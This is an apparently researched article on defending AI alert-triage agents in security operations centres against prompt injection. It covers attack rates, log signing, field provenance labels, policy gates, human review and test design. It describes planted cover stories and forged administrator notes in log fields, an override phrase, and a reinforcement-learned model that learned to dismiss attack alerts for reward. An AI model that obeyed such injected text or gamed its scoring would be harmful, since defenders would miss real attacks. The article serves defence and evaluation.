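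Better evidence comes from four kinds of attack that the researchers kept out of training, including encoded instructions and role-play. These succeeded 7.9% of the time against SecureCAI and 50.5% of the time against the model with general training. Ali and colleagues also mention attacks designed to evade their defence, but for those they report how closely the answers resembled the principles, not how often the attacks worked.

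The filter stopped fewer attacks than any of the trained models, and it lowered scores on harmless tasks by 16.5 percentage points because it removed legitimate material that resembled an attack. SOCs risk the same problem because security data routinely contains encoded commands and random-looking domain names, which a filter of this kind treats as unusual.

### Attackers who study the defence

A defence that stops a fixed list of texts may fail against new ones designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack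 success rates near zero.

These attackers could try many times and see the results. The branch-office attacker could do that only by practising on a copy of the same model or detector. The figures for AIOpsShield, the Wazuh design and SecureCAI are therefore best read as results against attackers who don't know the defence. AIOpsShield may hold up better than the other two, because improving the wording of an attack doesn't help if the model never sees it.

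### Results in recent system cards

A system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. Some cards now give prompt injection results by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and covers Opus 4.8 in a later article. The figures for Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the card, and those for GPT-5.6 come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

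| Model and date (2026) | Setting | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser, no safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
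| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser, safeguards on | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6, August | Various agent tasks, indirect injection | Rate per attempt | 2.9% to 3.8% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than they would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. At 17.8% per attempt, the attacker would have reached a 78.6% success rate against Opus 4.6 within eight attempts. In the test it took 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

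The setting mattered at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 never followed injected instructions in the coding test, but it often did when it worked through a graphical interface. The safeguards also made a large difference for Opus 4.8. A SOC that builds its own agent should check whether the same safeguards protect the model in that agent.

Comparing companies is harder. OpenAI generated its attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. The range for GPT-5.6 covers three versions of that model. VentureBeat notes that the card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only connectors to outside services and attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

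The newest models probably resist injection better than those in the table. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November. However, none of the settings in the table is alert triage, and a log field is more like the customer record that misled Fable 5 in Reco's test than like a coding task. A SOC would learn more from planting forged notes in its own alerts than from the 0.41% figure in the card.

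## Proving where a record came from

Filtering and training change how a model handles a record. A SOC can also check the record itself before any model reads it. For the branch-office web record, there are four things to establish:

- Origin: did `web-sensor-07` send it?
- Integrity: has anyone changed it since?
- Completeness: are other records missing?
- Truth: is what it contains correct?

As long as a sensor's key is safe, cryptography can show that a record came from that sensor and whether any records have been altered or are missing, but not whether their contents are true. A sensor that is working correctly signs whatever user agent string the client sends, so if an attacker uses that string to describe an attack as a scheduled test, the record still has a valid signature.

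### Signatures, counters and chains

Official guidance recommends this protection but leaves the details open. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published in 2024 with agencies from eight other countries, recommends encrypted connections, cryptographic verification of logs in transit and in storage, a separate network for stored logs, and strict limits on who can delete them. The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, tells organisations to decide how to protect logs at each stage and how to check that the protection works. NIST's *Log Management* page describes the guide as a draft under revision.

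The methods are much older than analyst models. Kelsey, Callas and Clemm (2010), in *Signed Syslog Messages*, specify an internet standard for signing records in syslog, a common logging format. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, add a chain that links each batch of records to the one before. A system that combines the two ideas works like this:

1. The sensor holds a private key, and the SOC registers the matching public key.
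2. The sensor numbers its records and computes a hash of each one. It also keeps a restart counter, so that numbering can begin again after a reboot without looking like a replay of old records.
3. The sensor signs the hashes of a whole batch together. The SOC checks the signature with the public key, which establishes origin and integrity.
4. Each batch includes a hash of the previous batch. Removing, swapping or rewriting a batch breaks the link to the next one.
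5. The collector, the program that receives the records, rejects any batch with a wrong signature, number or link. A skipped number means that a record is missing.
6. Deleting the newest batches from storage would leave a shorter but valid chain. The collector therefore regularly saves the latest number and hash in a separate system. Deletions of anything newer than the last such checkpoint can still go unnoticed.

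A valid signature shows that someone used the sensor's key, but the sensor may no longer be running its original software. Device attestation can reveal this. As the device starts, a security chip records a hash of each program that loads. When the SOC sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the hashes, and the SOC compares the hashes with those of approved software. In Canale's simulated company, mismatched startup hashes on a machine are one sign of an attack.

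| What the attacker does | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| Changes the web record on its way to the SIEM | Signature fails |
| Withholds the endpoint sensor's record | Number missing |
| Deletes the newest stored batch | Chain ends before the checkpoint |
| Replaces the sensor's software and restarts it | Attestation fails |
| Takes over the sensor while it is running | Usually everything passes |
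| Writes a cover story in `user_agent` | Everything passes |

Ordinary SIEM processing also interferes with signatures. Kelsey and colleagues warn that any change in transit, including a relay truncating a long message, makes the signature useless. A SIEM parser renames and splits fields, so the SOC has to verify each record before parsing it and keep the original. In He and Yu's design, everything derived from the originals, including a model's summary, references the exact range of records it came from.

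### A label for every field

The web record mixes the visitor's words with the server's measurements, so a single trust rating for the whole record, like OpenSec's trust tiers, is too coarse. Field-level provenance labels each value with who could have written it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) does this for robots controlled by language models. A destination that the robot reads from a sign gets the label "camera", however reasonable it looks. A policy then lists which labels may influence each part of the robot's mission. The label records where a value entered the system, not whether it is true.

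With the cover story in place, the labelled branch-office record might look like this:

```
{
  "time":       ["2026-11-17T09:14:02Z", "sensor"],
  "sensor":     ["web-sensor-07", "sensor"],
  "host":       ["branch-web-01", "sensor"],
  "source_ip":  ["203.0.113.24", "network"],
  "path":       ["/orders", "visitor"],
  "query":      ["id=17 OR 1=1", "visitor"],
  "user_agent": ["Example Testers, scheduled test, ticket 4471", "visitor"],
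  "status":     [200, "server"],
  "bytes_sent": [4812077, "server"]
}
```

A program should assign the labels from a fixed table, because injected text could lead a model to assign the wrong one. The table will have gaps, for instance when a software update adds a field. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) handles a similar problem for agents that work through a screen. It starts with the whole screen hidden and uncovers only what a rule marks as trusted, because hiding a harmless button makes the agent less useful, but showing the attacker's text breaks the safety guarantee. By the same reasoning, an unclassified log field should get the label "visitor". This default restricts a SOC's model less than hiding restricts a screen agent, because the model can still read the field.

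Labels are fairly easy to keep through parsing and correlation, since a program can copy each label along with its value. When a program merges several values into one, it can follow the rule in *APPA* (2026) that added data can keep or lower the level of trust but never raise it. A sentence built from `bytes_sent` and `user_agent` would therefore get the label "visitor". Manivannan and Alharthi also propose that correlation programs compare attacker-written fields only through salted hashes (hashes with an extra value mixed in). The program could then recognise the same user agent in two requests without handling its text.

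Summaries are harder to trace. Conventional tracking follows a value through a computer's memory, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that language models paraphrase and translate what they read, so the output may share no words with the attacker's text. The safe solution is to give a summary the lowest label of anything in the prompt. But then everything in a summary of the branch-office alert would be labeled "visitor", including the statement that the server sent 4.8 megabytes, and an agent that read only summaries would have no trustworthy evidence.

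Attaching a field reference to each claim in the summary would be more practical, because a program could then fetch the original value and its label. Manivannan and Alharthi require every factual claim in their agent's reports to follow from an item the agent collected. They found no unsupported claims in ten reports, but they checked by hand and had built the system themselves.

### Evidence for a "benign" verdict

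With labels in place, a program can enforce a simple rule: a "benign" verdict must rest on at least one field that the attacker could not write. Suppose the model answers:

```
{
  "verdict": "close",
  "reason": "scheduled security test",
  "evidence": ["web.user_agent"]
}
```

The program looks up `user_agent`, finds only the label "visitor" and keeps the alert open. Models can supply the necessary references, since Canale's triage models had to name the events they relied on. But the rule needs more than event numbers, because one web event contains both the visitor's text and the server's measurements.

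A model could satisfy the simple rule by adding `status` to the list, although a status of 200 doesn't show whether a test took place. The rule should therefore specify which checks each explanation requires. For a scheduled test, those could be the calendar and source-address checks described earlier. An alert whose explanation the rule doesn't cover would go to a person.

The model may also cite a trustworthy field but base its decision on the attacker's text. To check this, a program could remove the visitor-written fields and run the model again. If the verdict changes from "close" to "escalate", the attacker's text probably caused the change. This check needs a second model call for each alert the model would close, which is most of them. Manivannan and Alharthi suggest a similar test for the citations in their reports.

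Labels can go out of date during an attack. The label "server" is valid only while the attacker doesn't control the server, but at 09:14:04 the endpoint sensor reports a command shell on it. From then on, the program should treat everything that `branch-web-01` reports as attacker-writable. The remaining sources are the network detector, the office router's traffic count and the change calendar. If the intruder silences the endpoint sensor first, nothing will trigger this change, so a cautious SOC would treat the server's reports as attacker-writable for every alert about a possible takeover of the server.

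An attacker can also influence fields without writing them. Someone who downloads the orders a few at a time keeps `bytes_sent` small in every record, and the server records each number correctly. The rule therefore defends against cover stories and forged notes but not against disguised activity. There seems to be no published test of the rule on security alerts, so nobody knows how many harmless alerts it would keep open.

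### Telemetry that leaves out the prose

He and Yu go further than labelling and remove free text from the main record. Their sensors report changes of state (a service went from "ready" to "degraded"), measurements, relations between systems, and occasional snapshots of the full state. Each record is a short row of typed values in a fixed order. Stack traces, web request bodies and other free text go into separate storage, and the main record keeps only a reference with the text's type, length and hash. When an agent needs the text, it requests it, and a program checks the hash and delivers the text between markers that identify it as untrusted.

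An agent can read the rows directly or use a gateway, which tracks the state of all systems and returns a short summary of the relevant ones. A study by He and Yu compared both methods with ordinary logs on 120 deliberately caused faults in two test applications. To test prompt injection, they put 50 attack texts into web headers and error traces.

| What the agent read | Injections that worked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Injections that worked, GPT-4o | Tokens per incident, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
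|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text logs | 39 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 48,250 |
| Standard JSON logs | 31 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 34,180 |
| Compact rows | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 11,460 |
| Gateway overview | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3,820 |

The headline saving of 88.8% compares the gateway with JSON logs. The rows alone save 66.5%. The rest comes from the gateway selecting the relevant systems and working out in advance which health checks have failed, which depends little on how the sensors write their records. Claude's diagnostic recall also rose from 89% with JSON logs to 97% with the gateway.

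The zeros in the injection columns give almost no evidence about what happens when an agent reads an injection. In 48 of the 50 trials with each new format, Claude never opened the stored text, so it never saw the injection. In the other two, it opened the text and recognised the injection as untrusted data. No successful injections in two trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 84%. He and Yu acknowledge that the markers around opened text reduce the risk but do not guarantee safety.

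The attacker didn't adapt either. The researchers replayed the same 50 texts in every format, and their published example is a fake system alert with the familiar phrase about ignoring previous instructions. An attacker who knew the design would try to make the agent open the text, perhaps by causing an error that the structured fields can't explain. Both models date from 2024, so the high rates for ordinary logs may not apply to current models.

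The choice of incidents also favoured the design, because an agent can diagnose a crashed service or a slow network from numbers and states, without reading anything a visitor typed. To investigate the branch-office attack, it would often have to open `query`, and its safety would then depend on the markers.

The integrity results are more solid but less surprising. He and Yu altered stored records 500 times by flipping bits, omitting records, creating gaps and cutting off the end, and their program detected every alteration. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the program uses them correctly.

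The most useful result for a SOC may be the receipt that comes with every search, which shows whether the records for that period are complete. In 60 test questions, agents had to decide whether a healthy service had failed while a neighbouring one was having problems. They wrongly suspected the healthy service 26.7% of the time with ordinary logs and never with receipts. When the researchers made the network drop records in 30 further trials, the receipt showed the loss every time. Such a warning might have helped the triage agents described earlier, which dismissed nearly every attack alert when their searches came back empty. It wouldn't have helped if they had searched for the wrong name, and a complete set of records still contains only what the sensors detected.

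### Cheap devices, old equipment and captured sensors

Signing adds little overhead on a server. He and Yu measured about 0.27 microseconds of processor time and 0.67 bytes per record. Managing the keys is harder, because the company has to register a key for every device, replace it when it expires and revoke it when someone steals the device. A cheap camera may have no protected chip, so a thief could copy its key and sign false records from anywhere. If the manufacturer put the same key in every camera, a thief who stole one could impersonate them all.

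Kelsey and colleagues did not expect small embedded devices to use their standard. With the short messages such devices send, one signature would cover only nine records. Old industrial equipment may not produce detailed logs, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that heavy logging can disrupt it. The agency recommends recording the traffic to and from such equipment instead. The syslog standard lets a separate machine sign on a device's behalf, so a gateway could sign those recordings. Its signature would prove what reached the gateway, but an attacker between the device and the gateway could have changed the traffic before it arrived.

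No signature scheme detects a captured sensor that still has its valid key, and He and Yu exclude compromised machines and stolen keys from their guarantees. However, an intruder can't rewrite a batch that the collector has already accepted without breaking the chain. On the branch server, the web sensor logged the request two seconds before the command shell started. If the sensor sent that record immediately, the evidence is safe. If it was waiting to fill a batch of 256 records, an intruder who gained control in time could replace the record before the sensor signed it, and every check would pass. Signing each record separately would add 136 bytes per record instead of about half a byte, but this is probably worthwhile on a server that faces the internet.

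## Limiting what the model may decide

A genuine record can still lead a model to the wrong verdict, and none of the filters or training methods described so far rules that out. A SOC can instead assume that someone will eventually mislead the model, and limit the damage a misled model can do. Ordinary programs outside the model have to enforce these limits, so that no text in a prompt can change them.

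*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the "reference monitor" that J. P. Anderson described in 1972, a tamper-proof component that checks every access and is small enough to verify. In a SOC, the policy gate can do this job by restricting which alerts the model closes and which actions it requests, and by holding some decisions for a person.

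### Which alerts the model may close

When Gemini 4 triaged every alert by itself, it lost 31% of the detected attacks. Canale then built a complete pipeline in which fixed rules decide first:

1. Detection rules and learned baselines of normal behaviour turn events into signals. Each signal gets a weight, which is lower for rules that fire often.
2. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts. An example is a program breaking out of its container, the isolated environment it runs in.
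3. A program combines the other signals about each person, device or service into a risk score between 0 and 1. An alert requires a score of at least 0.7.
4. Alerts with a score of 0.9 or more also go straight to analysts, without a call to the model.
5. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts. It can close one only by answering "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

A new signal with weight *w* changes the risk score from *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). If the branch-office signals have weights of 0.6 for the network detector, 0.5 for the web sensor and 0.7 for the command shell, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.94. The alert then goes to a person, and the model never reads the cover story. If the endpoint sensor misses the shell, the score is 0.80 and the model may close the alert. An attacker who silences a sensor can therefore also move a case from the analysts to the model.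 Waiting may also help the attacker, because the score halves every six hours. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

In three simulated worlds of two days each, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Without the limits on closing, it would have missed four and cut false alarms to 3.3 a day. Checking the risk score before calling the model instead of afterwards avoided 19% of the calls without changing any decisions.

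Zero losses out of 25 is compatible with a true loss rate as high as 14%. Canale also generated three fresh worlds after fixing the design, and the model lost four of 128 detected attacks in them. The detectors missed far more. On the original worlds, they found 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune the rules but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types, and limiting what the model may decide cannot recover attacks that never raised an alert.

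### Spreading evidence over linked identities

Gemini 4 closed 170 alerts in the original three worlds, and 109 of them showed part of an attack. Each attack still had at least one alert that Gemini 4 had not closed.

The program creates spare alerts by passing 40% of each signal's weight to linked identities, such as the owner of a laptop or the account that a service runs under. It doesn't pass anything through an identity with more than 150 links, since that would raise scores across half the company. On the branch server, the database account would receive 0.24, 0.20 and 0.28 from the three signals, for a combined score of 0.56, which is too low for an alert. If the account then reads a table it has never used, a signal with a weight of 0.5, its score rises to 0.78 and the program raises a second alert. The case would then be lost only if the model closed both alerts.

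Canale tested this against an adaptive attacker. Eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model had a field the attacker could write to. In seven of them, the attacker put a cover story into every such field and revised it over four rounds, seeing the verdict each time. It never got all the alerts for an attack closed. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time another alert, which the attacker's text couldn't reach, stayed open. Gemini 4 had kept the eighth case open at first but closed it when asked again, without any cover story. The result is encouraging, but with only seven cases the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 41%, and the attacker was a small model.

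Linked evidence also creates more work. The pipeline opened 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 when signals stayed with one identity. A real SOC would probably merge the alerts about an attack into one incident, as Canale suggests. If the model could then close the whole incident with one answer, the extra alerts would no longer provide any protection. A SOC that merges alerts should apply the risk limit to the merged incident, or let the model close only individual parts of it.

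### A model that always states 0.9

The gate relies partly on the model's stated confidence in its own answers. The Brier score is one measure of how accurate that confidence is. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the triage tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18, so Flash-Lite's stated confidence was no better by this measure than a constant 50%.

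Canale also trained a small open model with four billion parameters, which a company could run on its own hardware if its logs must stay on site. Every training example contained a confidence of 0.9, so the model learned to write 0.9 in every answer, right or wrong. A confidence threshold therefore can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It lets every "benign" verdict through if set at 0.9 or lower and blocks them all if set higher, so only the risk limit still keeps attacks from being passed as benign.

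The table shows what happened when different models took the last place in the same pipeline.

| Model | False alarms a day | Attacks lost, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small model, one pass through the examples | 2.2 | 15 |
| Same, then reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Small model, two passes | 10.2 | 0 |

A SOC that judged these models by false alarms alone would choose the one that lost 15 attacks.

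In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each alert, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. It seems to have helped in the table, where the training data had included every attack type. Canale then left ten attack types out of the training data and tested the models on 83 alerts from four of them:

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
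|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14% to 34% | 43% to 86% | 94% to 99% |

All six runs made the model close more attack alerts of both kinds. The unseen types are less varied than they sound, because 56 of the 83 alerts concerned emergency access without an incident.

The scoring may explain the change. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore has the higher average score whenever *p* is below 0.4. For the branch office, where missing an attack was assumed to be 20 times as bad as checking a harmless alert,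 that limit should be about 0.05.

Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since a constant 0.9 does not reveal the model's estimate of *p*. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points lowers the limit to about 0.15, but closures of unseen attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs and rose from 68% to 70% in another. The training method rescales the scores within each group of eight answers, which cancels much of the effect of a larger penalty.

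A better confidence value could come from outside the text, such as the probability the model assigns to the word "benign", adjusted using alerts kept out of training. Canale suggests this but didn't test it.

### A closed list of actions

A policy gate for actions has to stop the model from writing commands of its own. In the design by Koutidis and colleagues, published in October 2026, the model can only name an intent from a fixed list: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It also supplies the target. The SIEM's manager program then does the rest:

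1. It checks that the intent is on the list.
2. It checks the target against a pattern for its type, so that only a valid IP address can follow "block an address".
3. It inserts the target into a command template for the operating system in question.
4. It checks that the finished command uses a permitted program and contains no characters that could start a second command.

The manager also caps the number of actions per cycle and requires a wait before repeating an action on the same target. These limits would slow down an attacker who tried to make the agent block hundreds of customers.

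In the live test described earlier, the target check would have rejected the proposal that took its target from the wrong field. This shows that the checks recognise a malformed target, but none of the 41 proposed actions ran, so the test doesn't show how the system behaves when it acts on its own. At least one alert contained injected text, and the model still chose the right address.

Koutidis and colleagues put a second defence in front of the model, a checking service built with the same NeMo Guardrails toolkit as the Wazuh design. It raised the share of hostile texts caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines, but the median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. When a smaller model decided which texts needed the full check, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of hostile texts. All 200 hostile texts came from collections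 of jailbreak requests, some of them disguised further, so the results are weak evidence of how well the service would catch forged scanner findings or cover stories.

### A permitted action against the wrong target

The branch-office attacker wants the agent to block the office's own gateway. Suppose its address is 198.51.100.1. The agent's request would then be:

```
{ "intent": "block_address", "target": "198.51.100.1" }
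```

Every check passes because the intent is on the list, the target is a valid address and the command contains nothing suspicious, yet the office goes offline. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intent and target remains open to attack. *SPA* (2026), which deals with agents that work across many requests, describes the same problem with bank transfers. The agent can follow exactly the steps its user intended and still send the money to an account the attacker supplied, without reading any malicious instruction.

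The obvious addition is a list of protected targets, such as gateways, domain controllers and the SIEM itself. Nguyen's rule that every part of a command must come from a trusted field is stricter. In the branch office case, the target would have to come from `source_ip`, so text in `user_agent` could no longer determine it. But if an attacker breaks into a supplier's server and attacks from there, `source_ip` will correctly show the supplier's address, and the agent would cut off the supplier. A time limit on every block would at least make this mistake temporary.

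Letting a model edit the rules weakens some gates. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of permissions, lets a language model write the permissions and, by default, update them as the agent reads new data. Narisetty and colleagues targeted that model with text that presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved. In tests with a small open model on banking, messaging and office tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack did no better, at 2.6%. The researchers suspect that the polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

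### Planning before reading the evidence

Other designs keep the attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions. A planning model receives the operator's request and the list of tools, while a reading model processes the untrusted data but has no tools. An ordinary program runs the plan and passes values between the two models.

CaMeL (2025) writes the whole plan in advance as a small program and labels each value with its origin, so that rules can check the value before a tool uses it. FIDES plans one step at a time and, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), hides untrusted values in variables, which the planner can pass on without reading. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for CaMeL on a standard set of office-style tasks. It completed 77% of them under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it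 is meant to stop succeeded.

For the branch office, the planner could write a plan to fetch the alert and the other records from the same minute, look up the change calendar, ask the reading model whether the request was an attack, and then escalate or close the alert. Nothing in `user_agent` can add a step that blocks the gateway, which is a real benefit when the agent has powerful tools.

But the last step depends on the answer from the reading model, whose input includes the cover story. If that answer is "no attack", the program closes the alert as planned. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the same limit in agents that operate a computer, where the separation protects which steps run but injected content can still change what the reading model reports.

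CaMeL's rules on data could forbid closing an alert based on untrusted values. But in triage the untrusted values are the evidence, so a strict rule would send nearly every alert to a person. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this, where untrusted data must determine the action, the deepest open problem for these defences. They also point out that the defences do nothing about misleading summaries, which CaMeL excludes from its goals, so the summary that called the SQL injection "routine application traffic" would get through.

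A fixed plan also suits an investigation poorly, because each search depends on what the last one found. Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL on longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed none of the tasks under attack. In a related test without attacks, plans written at the start matched what the task needed in only 10% to 16% of cases, while predicting just the next step worked in 59% to 72%. Under attack, none of the plans written at the start matched. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but an investigator who had to plan every search in advance would probably do badly too.

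The separation therefore works better for responding to an attack than for deciding whether one is happening. Once a person or a fixed rule has decided that the branch server is under attack, an agent can follow a prepared plan to isolate the server and save a copy of its memory without reading the web log again.

### Which decisions need a person

A company might divide the branch-office decisions like this:

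| Decision | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Search logs, draft a report | The agent |
| Block an outside address for an hour | The agent, if the address comes from a network field and isn't protected |
| Isolate the web server | The agent, if two separately controlled sensors report an attack; a person reviews it at once |
| Disconnect the office, delete a file, exempt an address from alerts | A person |

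What the model may decide depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. Agents in OpenSec often isolated harmless machines as well as the attacked one, so even a correct verdict is not enough to justify the more drastic actions.

Human review delays containment. Canale simulated responses to 73 attacks using the triage model's verdicts. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. With automatic containment, the median delay fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day. But the defenders contained only 17 attacks, because the model had closed the alerts for others. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day also hit harmless activity. The simulation included realistic delays for human reviewers but apparently assumed they made no mistakes.

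Human reviewers often approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks users for permission before running commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, people caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to a blog post by Hyrax on Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem "approval fatigue". An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same dangerous commands.

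Anthropic published these figures to explain why it had made the automatic mode the default, and the subjects were reviewing coding commands, not security alerts. An analyst who expects attacks may look more closely, but an attacker could deliberately tire analysts with the kind of password-guessing flood described earlier. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans give people more to disagree with, but people may also read a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. That is a reason to let the agent make low-stakes, reversible decisions by itself and save the analysts' attention for the others.

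*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the study of the AI Companion described earlier, provides the best evidence from a working SOC, in this case at a university. The Companion could only read data, and six experienced analysts chose when to use it. They used it on 108 tickets and reused at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports. They relied less on its conclusions, keeping its verdict in 67% of cases and its recommendation in 69%. In the 34 reports where they changed the recommendation, they removed the recommended action. They never added an action that the Companion hadn't recommended.

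Almost all of the analysts' corrections called for less action. Of 40 tickets that the Companion labelled uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as benign. Many of these involved a tunnelling service that the analysts knew students often use, but the Companion lacked that information. The published counts also imply that the analysts accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody checked the tickets independently. A successful cover story would also produce a "benign" verdict, and the study gives no example of an analyst overturning one.

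Practitioners seem aware of the danger. Those interviewed by Thurner and colleagues ranked overreliance on the model above hallucination as a concern. One wanted models tuned to miss fewer attacks even if they raised more false alarms, which would lengthen the queue. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's advice. Until someone runs it, we can only guess how often a busy analyst would catch a wrongly closed branch-office alert.

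How the Companion presented its evidence strongly affected whether analysts used it. At first it reported search results as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had a program attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts used the Companion for 1.4% of tickets in the four weeks before this change and 47.9% in the last four weeks of the study, though other improvements and staffing changes contributed to the increase. A screenshot lets an analyst quickly confirm that the model didn't invent a result, but it gives no protection if the attacker wrote the page. For example, a false entry in a public threat feed would look genuine in the screenshot.

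## Measuring whether a pipeline resists attack

A policy gate that worked in Canale's simulated company may fail in a real one, where the rules, sensors and prompts are different. A security team can check whether its own gate works by attacking its pipeline in a test. It should freeze the prompt, detection rules, thresholds and model version first, because if it keeps adjusting them after seeing the results, it will end up with settings that suit the test.

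### The same incident in five versions

The team needs a few dozen attacks, recorded or staged, and runs each one several times with a single change. For the branch office, the versions could be:

| Version | Change to the incident |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Neutral | Harmless text of similar length in `user_agent` |
| Injected instruction | A forged administrator's note in `user_agent`, asking to close the case |
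| Cover story | A testing firm's name and a ticket number in `user_agent` |
| Conflicting evidence | The endpoint sensor reports normal activity |

The neutral version shows how often the verdict changes without an attack. Without this baseline, the team would attribute every change to the attacker, including the roughly 10% that Canale found in the background.

The team should send the altered text to a test copy of the server in a real web request, rather than paste it into the prompt. Pandey and Bhujang point out that truncation, renaming and parser errors in a real pipeline could weaken or strengthen an injection, and their synthetic logs had none of these.

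Because every attack appears in every version, the team can compare results attack by attack. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed with the neutral text and 22 succeed with the cover story. Seven succeed with both, so 15 succeed only with the cover story and three only with the neutral text. If the wording made no difference, each of those 18 attacks would be equally likely to land in either group, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which both Zhang and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* use to compare methods on the same cases.

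The team should also run each version more than once. Wolf Solutions gave a reasoning model the same injected web attack twice, and the model rated it "high" the first time and "info" the second. Another model in that test produced output too garbled to contain a verdict, which made it seem to resist all eight injections. At full precision, the same model tried to obey all eight. The team should count unreadable answers separately and check what the pipeline does with them.

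Harmless incidents need the same treatment. They could include a genuine security test with an accurate note in the user agent, a nightly backup, and a customer whose surname contains an apostrophe. Pandey and Bhujang left their benign logs unaltered, so their results don't measure how often a defence would raise a false alarm over a genuine administrator's note. Some harmless incidents should also contain text that falsely blames a machine, because Seymour lists decoy investigations among attackers' goals.

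### Scores that a useless system can win

Four scores matter most, and a system that does no useful work can get a perfect result on any one of them:

| Score | How to get a perfect result |
|---|---|
| Lost cases | Escalate every alert |
| False alarms | Close every alert |
| Analyst time | Close every alert |
| Wrongful containment | Never contain anything |

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. Of the 1,247 alerts in *From Investigation Failures*, 1,022 were harmless, so a program that closed every alert would be right 82% of the time. The majority vote over three investigations was right about 90% of the time but missed more than half of the attack alerts.

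Tests of injection defences have a similar weakness. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns of a "false sense of security", because a defence can lower the attack success rate just by refusing many requests. In triage, a refusal usually means more work for analysts.

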